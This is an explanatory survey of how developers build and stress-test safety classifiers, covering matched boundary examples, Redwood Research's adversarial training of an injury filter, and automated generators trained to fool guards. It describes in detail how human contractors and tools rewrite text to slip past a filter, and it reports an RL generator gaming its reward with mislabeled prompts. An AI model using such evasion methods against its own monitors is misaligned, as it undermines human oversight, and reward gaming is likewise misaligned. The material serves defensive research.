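The last step is to divide the data into training, evaluation and test sets. If a program assigned records at random, a harmful prompt could land in the training set and its twin in the test set. The test would then partly measure whether the guard recognized a familiar topic. Astroware keeps everything that descends from one idea together, including the original prompt, its twin, the disguised versions and all the translations. The final dataset is mostly harmless, and nearly half of it lies close to a policy boundary:

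| Kind of prompt | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 440,545 | 35.0% |
| Harmless, close to a boundary | 602,769 | 47.9% |
| Broadly harmless | 216,137 | 17.2% |
| Total | 1,259,451 | 100% |

The broadly harmless prompts address a different kind of false alarm. A guard trained mostly on alarming topics may flag ordinary requests that are not close to harmful.

### HaloGuard 1.0's results

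Astroware reports that the smaller of its two HaloGuard models, with 0.8 billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 90.9 on seven English prompt benchmarks, with a false positive rate of 4.3% and a false negative rate of 9.5%. The best competing model, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 87.0. The larger HaloGuard model, with 4 billion parameters, averaged 92.1, but *HaloGuard 1.0* gives two inconsistent sets of error rates for it.

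These are the developer's own results, and some of the benchmarks were not entirely new to the model. The small model's largest leads over the best competitor were 7.9 points on ToxicChat and 7.0 on WildGuardTest, and training data from both sources had supplied style anchors. This overlap can't fully explain the results, because the model trailed the best competitor by 4.7 points on Aegis, which also supplied anchors. It led by 2.7 points on OpenAI's moderation benchmark, which is not among the listed anchor sources.

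The small model's false positive rate was much higher on another benchmark, PolyGuardPrompts. On the English prompts, it missed only 0.3% of the harmful ones but flagged 22.1% of the harmless ones, about five times the headline rate. It flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Hindi and 62.7% in Thai. Astroware attributes the failures in these two languages to sparse training data near the boundary. Translating both halves of each pair was not enough to teach the model the boundary in these languages.

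### How much do the twins contribute?

Astroware did not train a version of HaloGuard 1.0 without the matched pairs, so we can't tell from the model's scores how much the pairs helped. The scores could equally be due to the detailed policy, the style anchors or the amount of data.

HaloGuard 2.0 provides more direct evidence, and it concerns outputs. Lenin and colleagues first tried to reduce false alarms by relabeling 19,033 borderline outputs as safe, without adding closely matched harmful examples. The false positive rate halved, but recall fell by 17 points, which is much the same effect as raising the threshold for flagging outputs. They conclude that the classifier had started treating whole topics as safe.

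Lenin and colleagues then added harmful twins, but generated them with a different language model than the harmless ones. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but average F1 on the six public benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. They think the classifier had partly learned to recognize which model wrote each text. That skill would raise scores on a test set from the same generation process, but not on the public benchmarks.

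For the final version, one model wrote both answers to each prompt, at similar length and with similar vocabulary. In about half of the harmful answers, the harm begins after some safe text, such as a caveat or an apparent refusal. The developers generated the safe opening and the harmful continuation separately, so they know exactly where the harm starts and can label each token. A separate model checked both labels in every pair.

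Training on 106,043 of these outputs helped raise average F1 from 72.8 to 83.6. The share of harmful outputs missed fell from 30.2% to 19.5%, and the share of harmless ones flagged fell from 23.0% to 14.3%. On WildGuardTest, false alarms fell from 14.1% to 4.9%, but misses rose slightly, from 28.7% to 30.1%. In an earlier round, a model that received this extra training scored 69.1, below the 72.8 it started from, and improved only when the developers averaged its weights with those of the original model. The gain may be smaller on unfamiliar outputs because the developers based some of the new examples on errors from the same six benchmarks, although they removed copies and near-copies of the test items.

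A cleaner measurement of what boundary pairs add comes from training a language model to refuse requests, which is a related but different task. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, wanted a model to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. They turned harmful training prompts into pairs, each with a harmful paraphrase and a harmless request on the same topic. They tested the model on 1,539 pairs made from a separate set of prompts:

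| Refused by the model | Without boundary data | With boundary data |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless halves | 32.94% | 4.16% |
| Harmful halves | 91.88% | 87.72% |

With boundary data, the model wrongly refused 443 fewer harmless prompts and wrongly answered 64 more harmful ones. That trade is worthwhile if the two errors are about equally bad, but not if answering a harmful prompt is more than seven times as bad as refusing a harmless one. The same process wrote the training and test pairs, which probably makes the result look better than it is, and López-Ávila and colleagues caution that the datasets they compared were not perfectly matched.

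Harmless examples may also work better when they target particular cues. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes a method that extracts the phrases in harmful training data that a model learns to associate with refusal, then generates harmless requests around them. For example, a harmless request about databases might use "inject", "drop" and "execute" as ordinary terms. Refusal training with these requests balanced safety and usefulness better than training with a general set of harmless instructions, even with far fewer examples.

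### Use and mention

HaloGuard's developers listed likely confusions in advance, but Nagireddy, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) at IBM discovered one after building a classifier. Their small detector, described in *When in Doubt, Cascade*, was trained to find social bias in the outputs of language models, and it raised far too many false alarms. When they read outputs from Llama 2, a chat model from Meta, they first suspected that its long, evasive answers were confusing the detector. They later traced many of the errors to the difference between using a phrase and mentioning it. Llama 2 often wrote "It is not accurate to say that" followed by a stereotype, and the detector flagged the stereotype despite the denial.

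To fix this, they had a language model draw up a list of about 50 kinds of bias, then asked it repeatedly for a biased statement and an unbiased one on each. In about a day it produced nearly a million pairs, which they reduced to just over 300,000 distinct statements. They tested the detectors on 10,396 texts, half of them hate speech and half replies written to counter it:

| Training data | False positive rate | False negative rate |
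|---|---|---|
| 27,113 human-curated examples | 82.4% | 5.0% |
| The same, plus 1,055 generated examples | 70.6% | 4.0% |
| 1,050 generated examples | 43.3% | 9.4% |
| 189,669 generated examples | 36.6% | 4.1% |

The large generated set more than halved the false positive rate without increasing the share of hate speech missed. Even the 1,050 generated examples reduced false positives more than the human-curated set did, though the classifier then missed more hate speech. Mixing a few generated examples into the human-curated set helped much less, presumably because the human-curated examples outnumbered them by about 26 to 1.

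Nagireddy and colleagues also tried a cascade, in which the detector trained on human-curated data classifies every text and the one trained on generated data is run on the texts the first one flags. The second detector can only cancel flags, so it cannot catch harmful text that the first one missed. The cascade lowered the false positive rate a little further, to 32.7%, but raised the false negative rate to 8.3%.

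The generated pairs may not quite teach the intended distinction. One example pairs "Pagans are superficial and materialistic" with a statement that pagans have varied values and priorities. The second statement replaces a sweeping claim with a careful one and doesn't mention the stereotype. A detector could separate many such pairs by looking for words like "some" and "may", which wouldn't help it with a reply that quotes a slur to condemn it. This may be one reason the trained detector still flagged more than a third of the replies to hate speech. Llama Guard, a far larger model without this training, flagged only 9.3% of them and missed 5.4% of the hate speech. On another test, with only 180 texts, the generated data again reduced false alarms, but misses rose from 18.9% to 23.3%.

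### Using the examples to rewrite the policy

All these methods assume that the policy is already clear enough to generate examples from. Boundary examples can also help a developer work out what the policy should be. *Intent-based Prompt Calibration* (Levi, Brosh and Friedmann, 2024) used them to improve the written instructions for a language model acting as a classifier, without training the model.

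One system starts with a short instruction, such as asking whether a film review contains a spoiler. A language model writes reviews that are hard to classify, some with spoilers and some without, and a person or another model labels them. The classifier then judges the reviews using the current instruction. One model summarizes the classifier's mistakes, another writes a better instruction, and the cycle repeats with new examples aimed at the remaining weaknesses. Spoilers resemble subtle harm in that a review can give away an ending by hinting at it. The final instruction covered hints, which the original didn't mention, and listed topics that reviewers can safely discuss, such as acting and direction.

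In the experiment, GPT-4 Turbo supplied the correct labels by following a detailed hidden instruction that represented the user's wishes. With 50 training examples and GPT-4 Turbo as the classifier, the full system reached 88.4% accuracy on spoilers, compared with 83.3% without synthetic examples. Writing all the synthetic examples at the start, instead of adding harder ones in each round, gave 87.3%, a difference within the variation between runs. With the weaker GPT-3.5 as the classifier, accuracy was 72.6% for the full system, 62.6% without synthetic examples and 67.0% with all of them written at the start, so adding harder examples in each round seems to have mattered more for this model.

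Removing the summary of mistakes lowered GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy to 77.8%, a larger drop than removing the synthetic data caused. The hard examples were evidently of limited use without an explanation of what they had in common. Some of the synthetic data's benefit may also have come from adding more spoilers rather than from the examples' difficulty, since most of the real reviews contained no spoilers, while about half of the generated ones did.

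## How do people find what a classifier misses, and does training on it help?

Examples written from a policy cover only the mistakes that a developer foresees. To find others, the developer can ask people to get harmful text past a working classifier, then train the classifier on whatever gets through. This is called adversarial training, and developers often repeat it for several rounds. One of the most thorough attempts with human attackers was a 2022 project at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab. The team announced encouraging results, but wrote four months later that the announcement had been too positive.

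### Build it, break it, fix it

The closest precursor is *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* by Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019). Their classifier detected offensive messages written by people, not model outputs. They started with a version of BERT trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, then asked crowd workers to write offensive messages that it would mark as safe. A message counted as offensive if it was not OK to send in a friendly conversation with someone you had just met online.

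Workers could earn up to five points, with two tries for each, so they could learn from a failed attempt. The points were worth no money. After collecting 1,000 messages, the researchers retrained the classifier, and in the next round workers had to fool both the new version and the original. There were three rounds. For comparison, other workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages without having to fool a classifier.

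The average score fell from 4.56 points in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. The messages also became subtler, although nobody had asked for that. Words from a list of obscenities appeared in 18.2% of the comparison messages, 2.6% of those from the first adversarial round and 1.2% of those from the third. The word "not" appeared in 2.8% of the comparison messages and 9.8% of those from the third round. Annotators who didn't know which set each message came from found figurative language in 19% of a first-round sample and 11% of a comparison sample.

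The table gives F1 scores for the original classifier, a version retrained with the comparison messages, and a version retrained with the same number of adversarial messages.

| Test messages | Original | Retrained on comparison messages | Retrained on adversarial messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Comparison messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Adversarial messages | 0.0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |

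The zero is by design, because every offensive message in the adversarial set had fooled the original classifier. Training on adversarial messages raised the score on this test by 26 points more than training on ordinary ones. On the Wikipedia comments, recall rose from 81.5% to 86.1% but precision fell from 85.3% to 71.4%, so the retrained classifier raised many more false alarms.

The test behind the 67.6 was also somewhat easy, because workers wrote its messages under the same instructions as the training messages. The classifier did worse when Dinan and colleagues instead showed workers part of a conversation and had them continue it offensively. The workers' average score went back up to 2.89. In one conversation, a person says they love to read and the worker replies, "reading the menu doesnt count". The classifier was given only the reply, so more training on single messages could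 hardly have helped. A new version that was also given the conversation reached an F1 of 66.4 on such replies, compared with 59.0 for one that wasn't.

### A filter for injuries

The Redwood project's paper, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), used a language model that reads three sentences of a story and writes one more. An output classifier then reads all four sentences and scores how likely it is that a character is injured in the new one. If the score is above the threshold, the system discards the sentence and draws another, up to 100 times.

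The team used injuries as a stand-in for catastrophic behavior by future AI systems. They wanted a harm that ordinary people could recognize but no simple program could check, and hoped to reach a failure rate far below what machine learning researchers usually aim for. Under their policy, a sentence is injurious if its most natural reading states or implies that a living person or animal is newly injured, or that an earlier injury was worse than it seemed. The injury has to be at least as bad as a cut or bruise, and illness and death count.

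The initial training set had 166,210 snippets, each consisting of a three-sentence prompt and a continuation. Most came from fan fiction. Injuries are rare even there, so the team searched for likely injuries with rules such as matching "sliced" near a word like "sword" but not near "bread". This raised the share of injurious snippets to 10%. Contractors labeled the snippets, and the team treated "Unsure" as injurious to make the classifier cautious.

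Early in the project, the team mistakenly trained the story generator on only the first part of an alphabetically sorted archive, so many of its stories were about Alex Rider, a teenage spy. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (Filan, 2022), Ziegler, who led the project, agreed with the host that the tests might therefore cover only certain kinds of injury.

### Writing, paraphrasing and rewriting

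The team collected new examples in three ways. First, contractors wrote snippets by hand on a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if they thought it was injurious and it scored below 0.05. The score let them see whether each edit brought them closer to that threshold, whereas Dinan's workers had seen only a verdict.

Next, the team instructed the language model GPT-3 to paraphrase the handwritten snippets, changing names and details but keeping any injury. The team threw out the paraphrases that the classifier already flagged, and people labeled the rest. Checking a snippet for an injury is much faster than writing a new snippet, so this method produced the most examples.

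For the third set, contractors started with an injurious snippet and rewrote it using a word-substitution tool. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score, and clicking on a word listed plausible replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the score. The contractors had to lower the score without removing the injury.

Ziegler and colleagues record one such session. The starting text, in which a character expected to search through more than a hundred bodies, scored 0.67. A few suggested changes, including replacing the character's binoculars with a rifle, lowered the score to 0.27, and further substitutions lowered it to 0.066 and then 0.0059. A manual edit raised it to 0.072. After 23 minutes, the score was 0.002 and the text had become rather strange.

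| Source | Training examples | Labeled injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrased by GPT-3 | 12,514 | 21% |
| Rewritten with the tool | 4,904 | 62% |

These percentages imply about 6,400 injurious examples, of which only about 2,600 were paraphrases. Labelers judged the other four-fifths of the paraphrases harmless, as the classifier already had, so training on them probably helped little.

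The team then compared the original classifier with three others, each trained with one more source of added examples than the last. All four used 166,210 snippets, because the team removed ordinary snippets to make room for the new ones, so any difference would come from the kind of data rather than the amount. The added examples made up 11% of the final training set.

### A very cautious threshold

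To choose a threshold, the team had contractors compare filtered continuations with unfiltered ones, and took the lowest threshold that didn't make the stories noticeably worse. This was about 0.002, and the system discarded any sentence that scored above it. Contractors preferred the filtered version in just over 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no loss in quality.

Such a low threshold produces many false alarms. Each classifier flagged about 25% of harmless continuations, and a few prompts, including one about mixing a potion and another about catching a fish, never got a continuation past the filter in 100 tries. The stories were hardly worse, because a story can continue in many ways and the system could generate another continuation. Ziegler agreed with Filan that such a low threshold would probably not work for a task with fewer good answers. Someone who asks a chatbot about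 a drug dose needs one particular answer, and a filter that blocked a quarter of harmless replies would be useless to most operators.

The threshold accounts for most of the system's reliability. Ziegler and colleagues tested all four classifiers on 100,033 new snippets, of which 2,447 were injurious. The original missed 2 of these, and the three later ones missed 3, 2 and 2. Without a filter, 2.4% of continuations contained an injury. Allowing for the repeated draws, the team estimates that filtering would reduce this to about 3 in 100,000 with the original classifier and about 2 in 100,000 with the final one. The original classifier therefore cut injuries roughly 800-fold before any adversarial training.

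These counts are too small to rank the classifiers. Two misses in a test are consistent with an expected count of about 0.2 to 7 for tests of that size, so adversarial training could have halved or doubled the miss rate undetected. Higher thresholds let more injuries through, which makes comparison easier, but they showed no meaningful difference either. Training on the added examples seems to have neither helped nor hurt performance on ordinary stories.

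The few injuries the classifier missed were mostly ambiguous. In one, a character tells another that he "didn't look so good" the last time they met, which could mean he had been hurt or was just drunk.

### Twice as long to find a miss

Adversarial training made the classifier harder to fool. The table shows the average time contractors took to find a miss, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

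| | Original classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

In the main test with the tool, contractors each attacked a randomly chosen classifier every day without knowing which one it was, and other contractors checked that the rewrites were injurious. The final classifier caught most of the rewrites that had fooled the earlier ones. Rewrites that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so the training had fixed some weaknesses without adding many new ones.

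Still, a doubling is a modest gain for a project meant to eliminate failures. A contractor with the tool needed 26 minutes to fool the final classifier, not much longer than the 20 minutes a contractor without the tool needed to fool the original, so giving attackers a better tool undid most of the benefit.

The remaining misses were also somewhat milder. One researcher rated ten snippets per classifier for how serious and how clear the injury was, without knowing which classifier had missed each snippet. The worst snippet in the original classifier's sample is about a character who has lost a hand. In the final classifier's worst snippet, a dead woman meets her father in the afterlife, which only implies that he has died too. Forty snippets rated by one person is weak evidence, but it fits the team's general impression that contractors relied more on implied injuries as the classifier improved.

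Some of these misses may not have been real. Because of a misunderstanding with the labeling firm, people labeling the test data couldn't answer "Unsure", and many ambiguous snippets were labeled injurious. Labelers disagreed about 10.2% of the adversarial test snippets and only 0.4% of the ordinary ones, though nearly all the ordinary snippets were plainly harmless and therefore easy to agree on. If contractors attacking the final classifier submitted more of these doubtful cases, the time needed to find a clear miss may have more than doubled.

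### The reassessment

The team itself made the case for a smaller benefit. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (September 2022), Ziegler wrote that the project had fallen well short of its target and that the team regretted giving a misleading impression of its success.

In the most striking failure, a team member spent about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool and produced a snippet in which a couple talk peacefully in a garden until "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly". The dying man then shouts garbled advice about patrol vehicles and nighttime spying. Any careful reader would label the snippet injurious, but the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being so, below even its very cautious threshold.

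A story generator might never write such a thing. The team considered accepting only text that the generator might plausibly produce, as Ziegler explained to Filan, but decided against it because the rule would have made the contractors' work harder, and because a future model that was trying to get something past its filter wouldn't keep to its usual style. The example therefore matters when the worry is deliberate evasion. For accidental harm in ordinary stories, the 100,033 random snippets are better evidence, and the classifier did well on them.

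The second finding was that the classifier had barely learned the adversarial examples. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it would have passed more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted rewrites. Ziegler and colleagues list 1,513 rewrites in that set, about two-thirds of them injurious, so the classifier would have caught at most 15 of roughly 1,000 injuries. At the 0.18% threshold it actually used, it missed very few snippets of this kind. Most of the injurious rewrites must therefore have scored between 0.18% and 50%, so only an extremely cautious filter would have caught them. Some may have scored above 0.18% from the start, since contractors collecting training examples only had to get a snippet's score below 5%. An operator who can't tolerate 25% false positives would have gained very little from this training.

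*Takeaways* also suggests that much of the measured gain came from recognizing the attackers' style. Ziegler only suspects this, and the project did not test it directly. Text altered word by word to lower a score often reads oddly, and a classifier can learn to flag odd text without getting any better at spotting injuries. Lenin and colleagues suspected something similar when their harmful and harmless twins came from different language models. The contractors who attacked without the tool also took about twice as long on the final classifier, which suggests that it had learned more than the tool's quirks. But its training data also included handwritten examples, so it may have learned to recognize their style too.

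### Why the worst failures were never in the training data

*Takeaways* traces the blatant failure to the instructions, which told contractors to get the score as low as possible while keeping the snippet injurious. Contractors could do this by disguising a serious injury or by making the injury so slight or indirect that it barely counted. The second is usually easier, so most of the examples were borderline.

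The post gives a typical example. In the prompt, a woman cuts someone's throat with some difficulty, and a companion remarks that she made it look hard. In the continuation, she replies that he made it look easy the day before. A reader can infer that he cut another throat, but the sentence doesn't describe it.

The problem is clearer in symbols. Let t(x) be the classifier's score for snippet x. The contractors had to

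minimize t(x), provided that x is injurious.

Scores generally rise with the severity and clarity of the injury, so the best answers to this problem tend to lie on the policy boundary. Someone looking for the worst failures should instead

maximize the severity of x, provided that t(x) is below the threshold.

Suppose a contractor has two drafts. One describes a killing in odd language and scores 0.04, and the other vaguely implies a bruise and scores 0.01. Both can be submitted because they score below 0.05. The bruise is the better draft under the first rule, while the killing is better under the second. If contractors follow the first rule for a few thousand such choices, the training set will fill with vaguely implied minor injuries. Dinan's workers had a similar incentive, since they earned the same point for a mild insult as for a vicious one.

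The contractors' habits narrowed the examples further. Surge AI, a data-labeling firm that supplied many of the contractors, chose people with a background in creative writing, some understanding of AI and a lot of patience. The contractors' first tricks, such as euphemisms and double negatives, failed. They then found a few that worked, including figurative descriptions and injuries that the reader has to deduce, and developed variations on them. Ziegler told Filan that the contractors relied on a handful of strategies and had almost certainly left others unexplored. The researchers used the same tool with different strategies and found more blatant failures.

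The example of the man whose eyes exploded suggests that unusual surrounding text can make a classifier miss even an explicit death. Training on faint injuries in normal prose doesn't teach a classifier to cope with such text, so one that catches hints of an injury may still miss an open description of one.

For Redwood's purpose, the contractors mostly wrote the wrong examples. A developer worried about subtle harm would find them more useful, because a classifier for subtle harm tends to miss injuries that the reader has to infer. But that developer can't assume the classifier will also catch blatant harm, and will need reliable labels for the cases on which labelers disagree most.

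### Proposed remedies

The first remedy in *Takeaways* is to ask contractors for the most serious injury that gets past the classifier, and to improve the tool so that they can find it. Ziegler guesses that the existing tool already speeds up the search for blatant failures by much more than the factor of two measured for borderline ones.

The second is to retrain much more often. The team updated the target classifier only once while contractors were collecting tool-assisted rewrites, so a trick that worked usually kept working. If the team retrained after each small batch, each trick would soon stop working and contractors would have to find new ones. Frequent retraining might also deal with the problem of style. Once a classifier flags everything that looks like an attack, only text that looks ordinary can get through, and training on that text should help with ordinary harm. Dinan's results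 partly support this idea. Retraining after every 1,000 messages made the same attack much harder, but a different attack, which used the conversation, was easier again. This suggests that changing the kind of attack may matter as much as adding rounds.

In the interview with Filan, Ziegler also regretted the broad definition of injury. He would have preferred a narrow definition for testing, covering only clear injuries, and a wider one for training, to leave a safety margin. An implied bruise would then count as harmful in training, but missing it in testing would not count as a failure. This works when false alarms do little harm, as in a story generator. It conflicts with training on matched pairs, because the harmless example in each pair is only just harmless, and the wider definition could label it harmful.

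*Takeaways* goes further and suggests counting only injuries that the continuation vividly describes. The team cared most about AI systems that cause harm deliberately and skillfully, whereas a classifier that overlooks a hint does so by mistake. A narrower definition would make the task a better model of that danger, but it wouldn't help a developer who wants to catch subtle cases, because it would remove them.

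The team also had some success with the committee method from active learning, in which people label the snippets that several classifiers disagree on. Ziegler told Filan that this taught the classifier more per label than their usual method, but that the improvement was too small to include in the paper.

### Was the method at fault?

In *Takeaways*, Ziegler argues that poor choices in the training process could explain the project's weak results, and he does not think they show that adversarial training fails. The model's size is an obvious possible cause. The classifier had 304 million parameters, and he doubts that such a small model could learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples. If it can't detect when a sentence implies a death, training it on more such sentences may not help.

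The low scores on held-out rewrites fit this explanation. So does an informal experiment in which Ziegler and colleagues repeated the adversarial examples three to five times in the training data. This made almost no difference, so the problem was probably not that there were too few adversarial examples relative to ordinary snippets. The researchers predict that a larger model would make far fewer mistakes but leave them in much the same position, because even the best models of the time failed to understand many things that people understand.

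The project can't separate these explanations, because the team never varied only the model's size or only the contractors' instructions. It does show that training on several thousand carefully collected adversarial examples can double an attacker's work and still let the attacker find a blatant failure within an hour. The team next studied simpler tasks in which a program can recognize every failure, partly to find out whether training on weak attacks can protect against strong ones.

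Human attackers are also slow. At 26 minutes per miss, finding 1,000 new examples that the final classifier misses would take more than 430 hours, not counting the time to check the labels. The team had tried to train a language model to attack the classifier, but its output tended to be repetitive and often produced false alarms instead of misses.

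## Can a machine find or elicit boundary examples?

Redwood's contractors needed 26 minutes to find each miss, so a developer who wants thousands of examples has good reason to automate the search. A program can write new text that is hard to classify, or it can search existing datasets for hard cases. Developers train most language models not to write anything harmful, which is a problem for programs that write text but not for human attackers.

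### Why harmful outputs are scarce

A classifier that screens outputs has to learn from harmful outputs, but safety-trained models seldom produce them. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) call this a paradox in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, because better safety training leaves fewer examples for training the classifier that is supposed to catch its failures.

Models often refuse to write harmful text. *ToxiLab* (2024), which tested open models as sources of toxic text, found that Gemma and Bloom refused often enough to leave gaps in the dataset. *ToxiGAN* (2026) describes similar reluctance in GPT-4 and Llama 3, and suggests that even lightly restricted models such as Mistral tend to produce polite text.

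Models that do comply often write the wrong kind of harmful text. In *ToxiLab*, they tended to repeat themselves and write obvious statements, which teach a classifier little about subtle harm. Fine-tuning them made their text subtler and more varied, but also produced duplicates.

Synthetic text is generally repetitive. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) measured a lexical diversity of 89.15 for human answers and 79.60 for generated ones, and larger models did no better than small ones. This repetition can affect models trained on the text. *So let's replace this phrase with insult* (2025) compared models trained to rewrite toxic text politely, using either toxic text from language models or human-annotated data. In the comparison with the largest gap, GPT-4.1 preferred the model trained on human data in 62% of non-tied cases.

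### Writing against a classifier's score

One early method for getting subtler text let a classifier influence each word. In *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3, which at the time readily wrote toxic text, a few sentences about a minority group, either neutral or subtly hateful, and had it continue the list. This produced 274,186 statements about 13 groups, half of them intended to be toxic. Over 98% contained no slurs or profanity.

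For 14,174 of these statements, they added a method called ALICE, in which a hate-speech classifier checks the text as GPT-3 writes it. The program keeps several partial sentences at once and ranks possible next words by

λ_L log p_LM + λ_C log p_CLF.

Here p_LM is the probability that GPT-3 assigns to the next word, and p_CLF is the probability that the classifier assigns to the *wrong* label for the text so far. The wrong label is "harmless" if the example sentences were hateful and "toxic" if they were neutral. Both weights were 0.5, so the ranking depends on the product of the two probabilities. Suppose GPT-3 gives one word a probability of 0.20 and another 0.10, and the classifier's probability of "harmless" would be 0.1 after the first and 0.6 after the second. The products are 0.02 and 0.06, so the program ranks the second word higher.

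A sentence generated from hateful examples can be scored "harmless" if it either disguises the hate or leaves it out. Redwood's contractors had a similar choice. To see which the generated sentences did, Hartvigsen and colleagues had people rate two samples. The smaller had 250 statements, with one guided and one unguided statement for each prompt. The larger had 8,960 statements from differing prompts.

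| Statements that matched their intended label | Small sample, unguided | Small sample, guided | Large sample, unguided | Large sample, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended as toxic | 67.7% | 40.3% | 57.9% | 66.9% |
| Intended as harmless | 95.2% | 92.1% | 90.0% | 93.2% |

The two samples give conflicting results on whether guidance removes the hate. The smaller one allows a fairer comparison because it holds the prompt constant, but it includes only 62 toxic prompts. In both samples, at least a third of the guided statements intended as toxic were not clearly toxic to the raters. The statements intended as harmless matched their label much more often, so the method is better suited to producing hard negatives.

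Guidance made the statements harder to classify. In the large sample, HateBERT, the classifier that ALICE uses, misclassified 59.0% of the toxic guided statements and 26.9% of the toxic unguided ones. But training on guided statements was no more useful. Hartvigsen and colleagues trained two classifiers on equal numbers of guided and unguided statements, using the intended labels, and tested them on three sets of human-written text. HateBERT's average AUROC was 0.60 with guided statements and 0.62 with unguided ones. The other classifier, a version of RoBERTa, averaged 0.62 with guided statements and 0.60 with unguided ones. Training on both kinds raised the average to 0.68 for HateBERT and 0.63 for RoBERTa, but it doubled the amount of data.

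The classifiers also seem to have learned the quirks of each generation method. HateBERT trained on guided statements had an AUROC of 1.00 on other guided statements and 0.80 on unguided ones. When trained on unguided statements, it had an AUROC of 0.80 on guided statements and 0.95 on unguided ones.

### Generators trained to fool the classifier

ALICE influences GPT-3's choice of words without changing the model. Reinforcement learning does change the generator, making it more likely to write text that earns high rewards. *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2023) used this method to elicit implicitly toxic replies from a model by rewarding them more than openly toxic or harmless ones. *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025) describes a related contest in several languages, in which the generator learns from the texts that a guard model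 misclassifies, the guard trains on the new texts, and the cycle repeats.

Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, tried such a contest at Apple. Their guard had 300 million parameters and classified prompts, not outputs. The generator's reward was the guard's loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the guard gives the intended label. A harmful prompt has a reward of 0.69 if the guard gives the "harmful" label a probability of 0.5, and 3.91 if the probability is 0.02. The reward therefore favours prompts that the guard confidently misclassifies over prompts near its boundary.

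But the loss measures the guard's mistake only if the intended label is right. A generator asked for a harmful prompt can also get a loss of 3.91 by writing a harmless one, which the guard correctly scores at 0.02. This is much easier than writing a harmful prompt that the guard misses, and the generator soon produced both harmless prompts labeled harmful and harmful prompts labeled safe. One of the supposedly safe prompts was a request for ways to manipulate people into thinking something is happening. Training a guard on these mislabeled examples teaches it to make mistakes. With less constrained reinforcement learning methods, the generator quickly broke down and produced text such as rows of symbols or the same code comment repeated.

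The table shows results on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts. AUPR summarizes precision and recall over all thresholds, so it doesn't depend on which one the operator picks.

| Guard's additional training data | F1 | AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 73.7 |
| 10,000 prompts from a generator fine-tuned on hard examples | 57.2 | 78.3 |
| Prompts from a generator trained by reinforcement learning | 56.6 | 77.6 |
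| Prompts after a second round of reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 69.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning improved the guard's ranking of prompts but lowered its F1, which might have risen instead with a new threshold. On three other test sets, fine-tuning raised F1 by 2 to 3.5 points. Reinforcement learning did slightly worse than fine-tuning after one round and much worse after two.

The fine-tuned generator learned from existing examples on which the guard had an above-average loss. Ilin and colleagues first discarded the 20% with the highest loss, since many of these were probably mislabeled. This precaution is sensible, but it also discards the guard's genuine confident misses, because loss alone doesn't distinguish them from labeling errors.

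In a separate experiment, they filtered a million synthetic prompts to keep those closest in meaning to real ToxicChat prompts, which raised F1 from 55 to 77. The comparison favors this method because the real prompts came from the same dataset as the test. Still, prompts that resembled real traffic seem to have helped more than prompts that were hard to classify.

With a reliable check on labels, the generator would no longer be rewarded for mislabeled examples. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) uses such a check to train a guard that judges the actions of AI agents. The system runs each action in an isolated environment and discards cases that its verifier can't judge. Before retraining the guard, it mixes new cases with saved ones, using equal numbers of compliant and violating actions. A program can check whether an agent deleted a file it was supposed to keep, but not whether financial advice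 is reckless.

### Staying close to known examples

Rad, Purpura and colleagues (2025), in *GRAID*, control the position of new examples without consulting a classifier's score. The system, developed at Capital One, produces training data for guards that classify prompts. Language models represent each token by an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. GRAID adds up the embeddings of all the tokens in an existing prompt to get a target vector t. It then trains Llama 3.1 8B to reconstruct the prompt from t and the prompt's category of harm, by minimizing

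cross-entropy + α Σᵢ wᵢ ‖t − eᵢ‖.

The first term penalizes differences from the original wording. The second penalizes the distance between t and the embeddings eᵢ of the new text's tokens. The weights wᵢ are largest for the tokens closest to t, so the new text needs only one token near t. The developers set α to 3 after trying several values.

The sum doesn't record word order, so the model can't recover the original text exactly and writes something similar instead, which adds variety. But two texts can share a position in this space and lie on opposite sides of the policy boundary. For example, "Call a doctor, don't wait" and "Wait, don't call a doctor" contain the same words and, apart from punctuation and capitals, have the same sum. GRAID places new examples near old ones, which may not be close to any boundary.

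A second stage restores variety among the examples. A language model rewrites each prompt, and the system accepts the rewrite only if it differs enough from the original, keeps the same label and makes at least one of the requested changes. If a rewrite fails, an evaluating model explains why and the first model tries again. Rad and colleagues used Mixtral for the rewriting because safety-trained models such as Llama 3 were worse at producing malicious prompts.

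They tested two small classifiers, ModernBERT and RoBERTa, on two public datasets. The table gives F1 scores.

| Training data | ModernBERT, BeaverTails | ModernBERT, WildGuard | RoBERTa, BeaverTails | RoBERTa, WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 57 | 68 | 63 | 65 |
| With first-stage prompts added | 67 | 73 | 70 | 73 |
| With prompts from both stages added | 68 | 77 | 73 | 77 |
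| The same, but without the second-stage checks | 63 | 76 | 70 | 73 |

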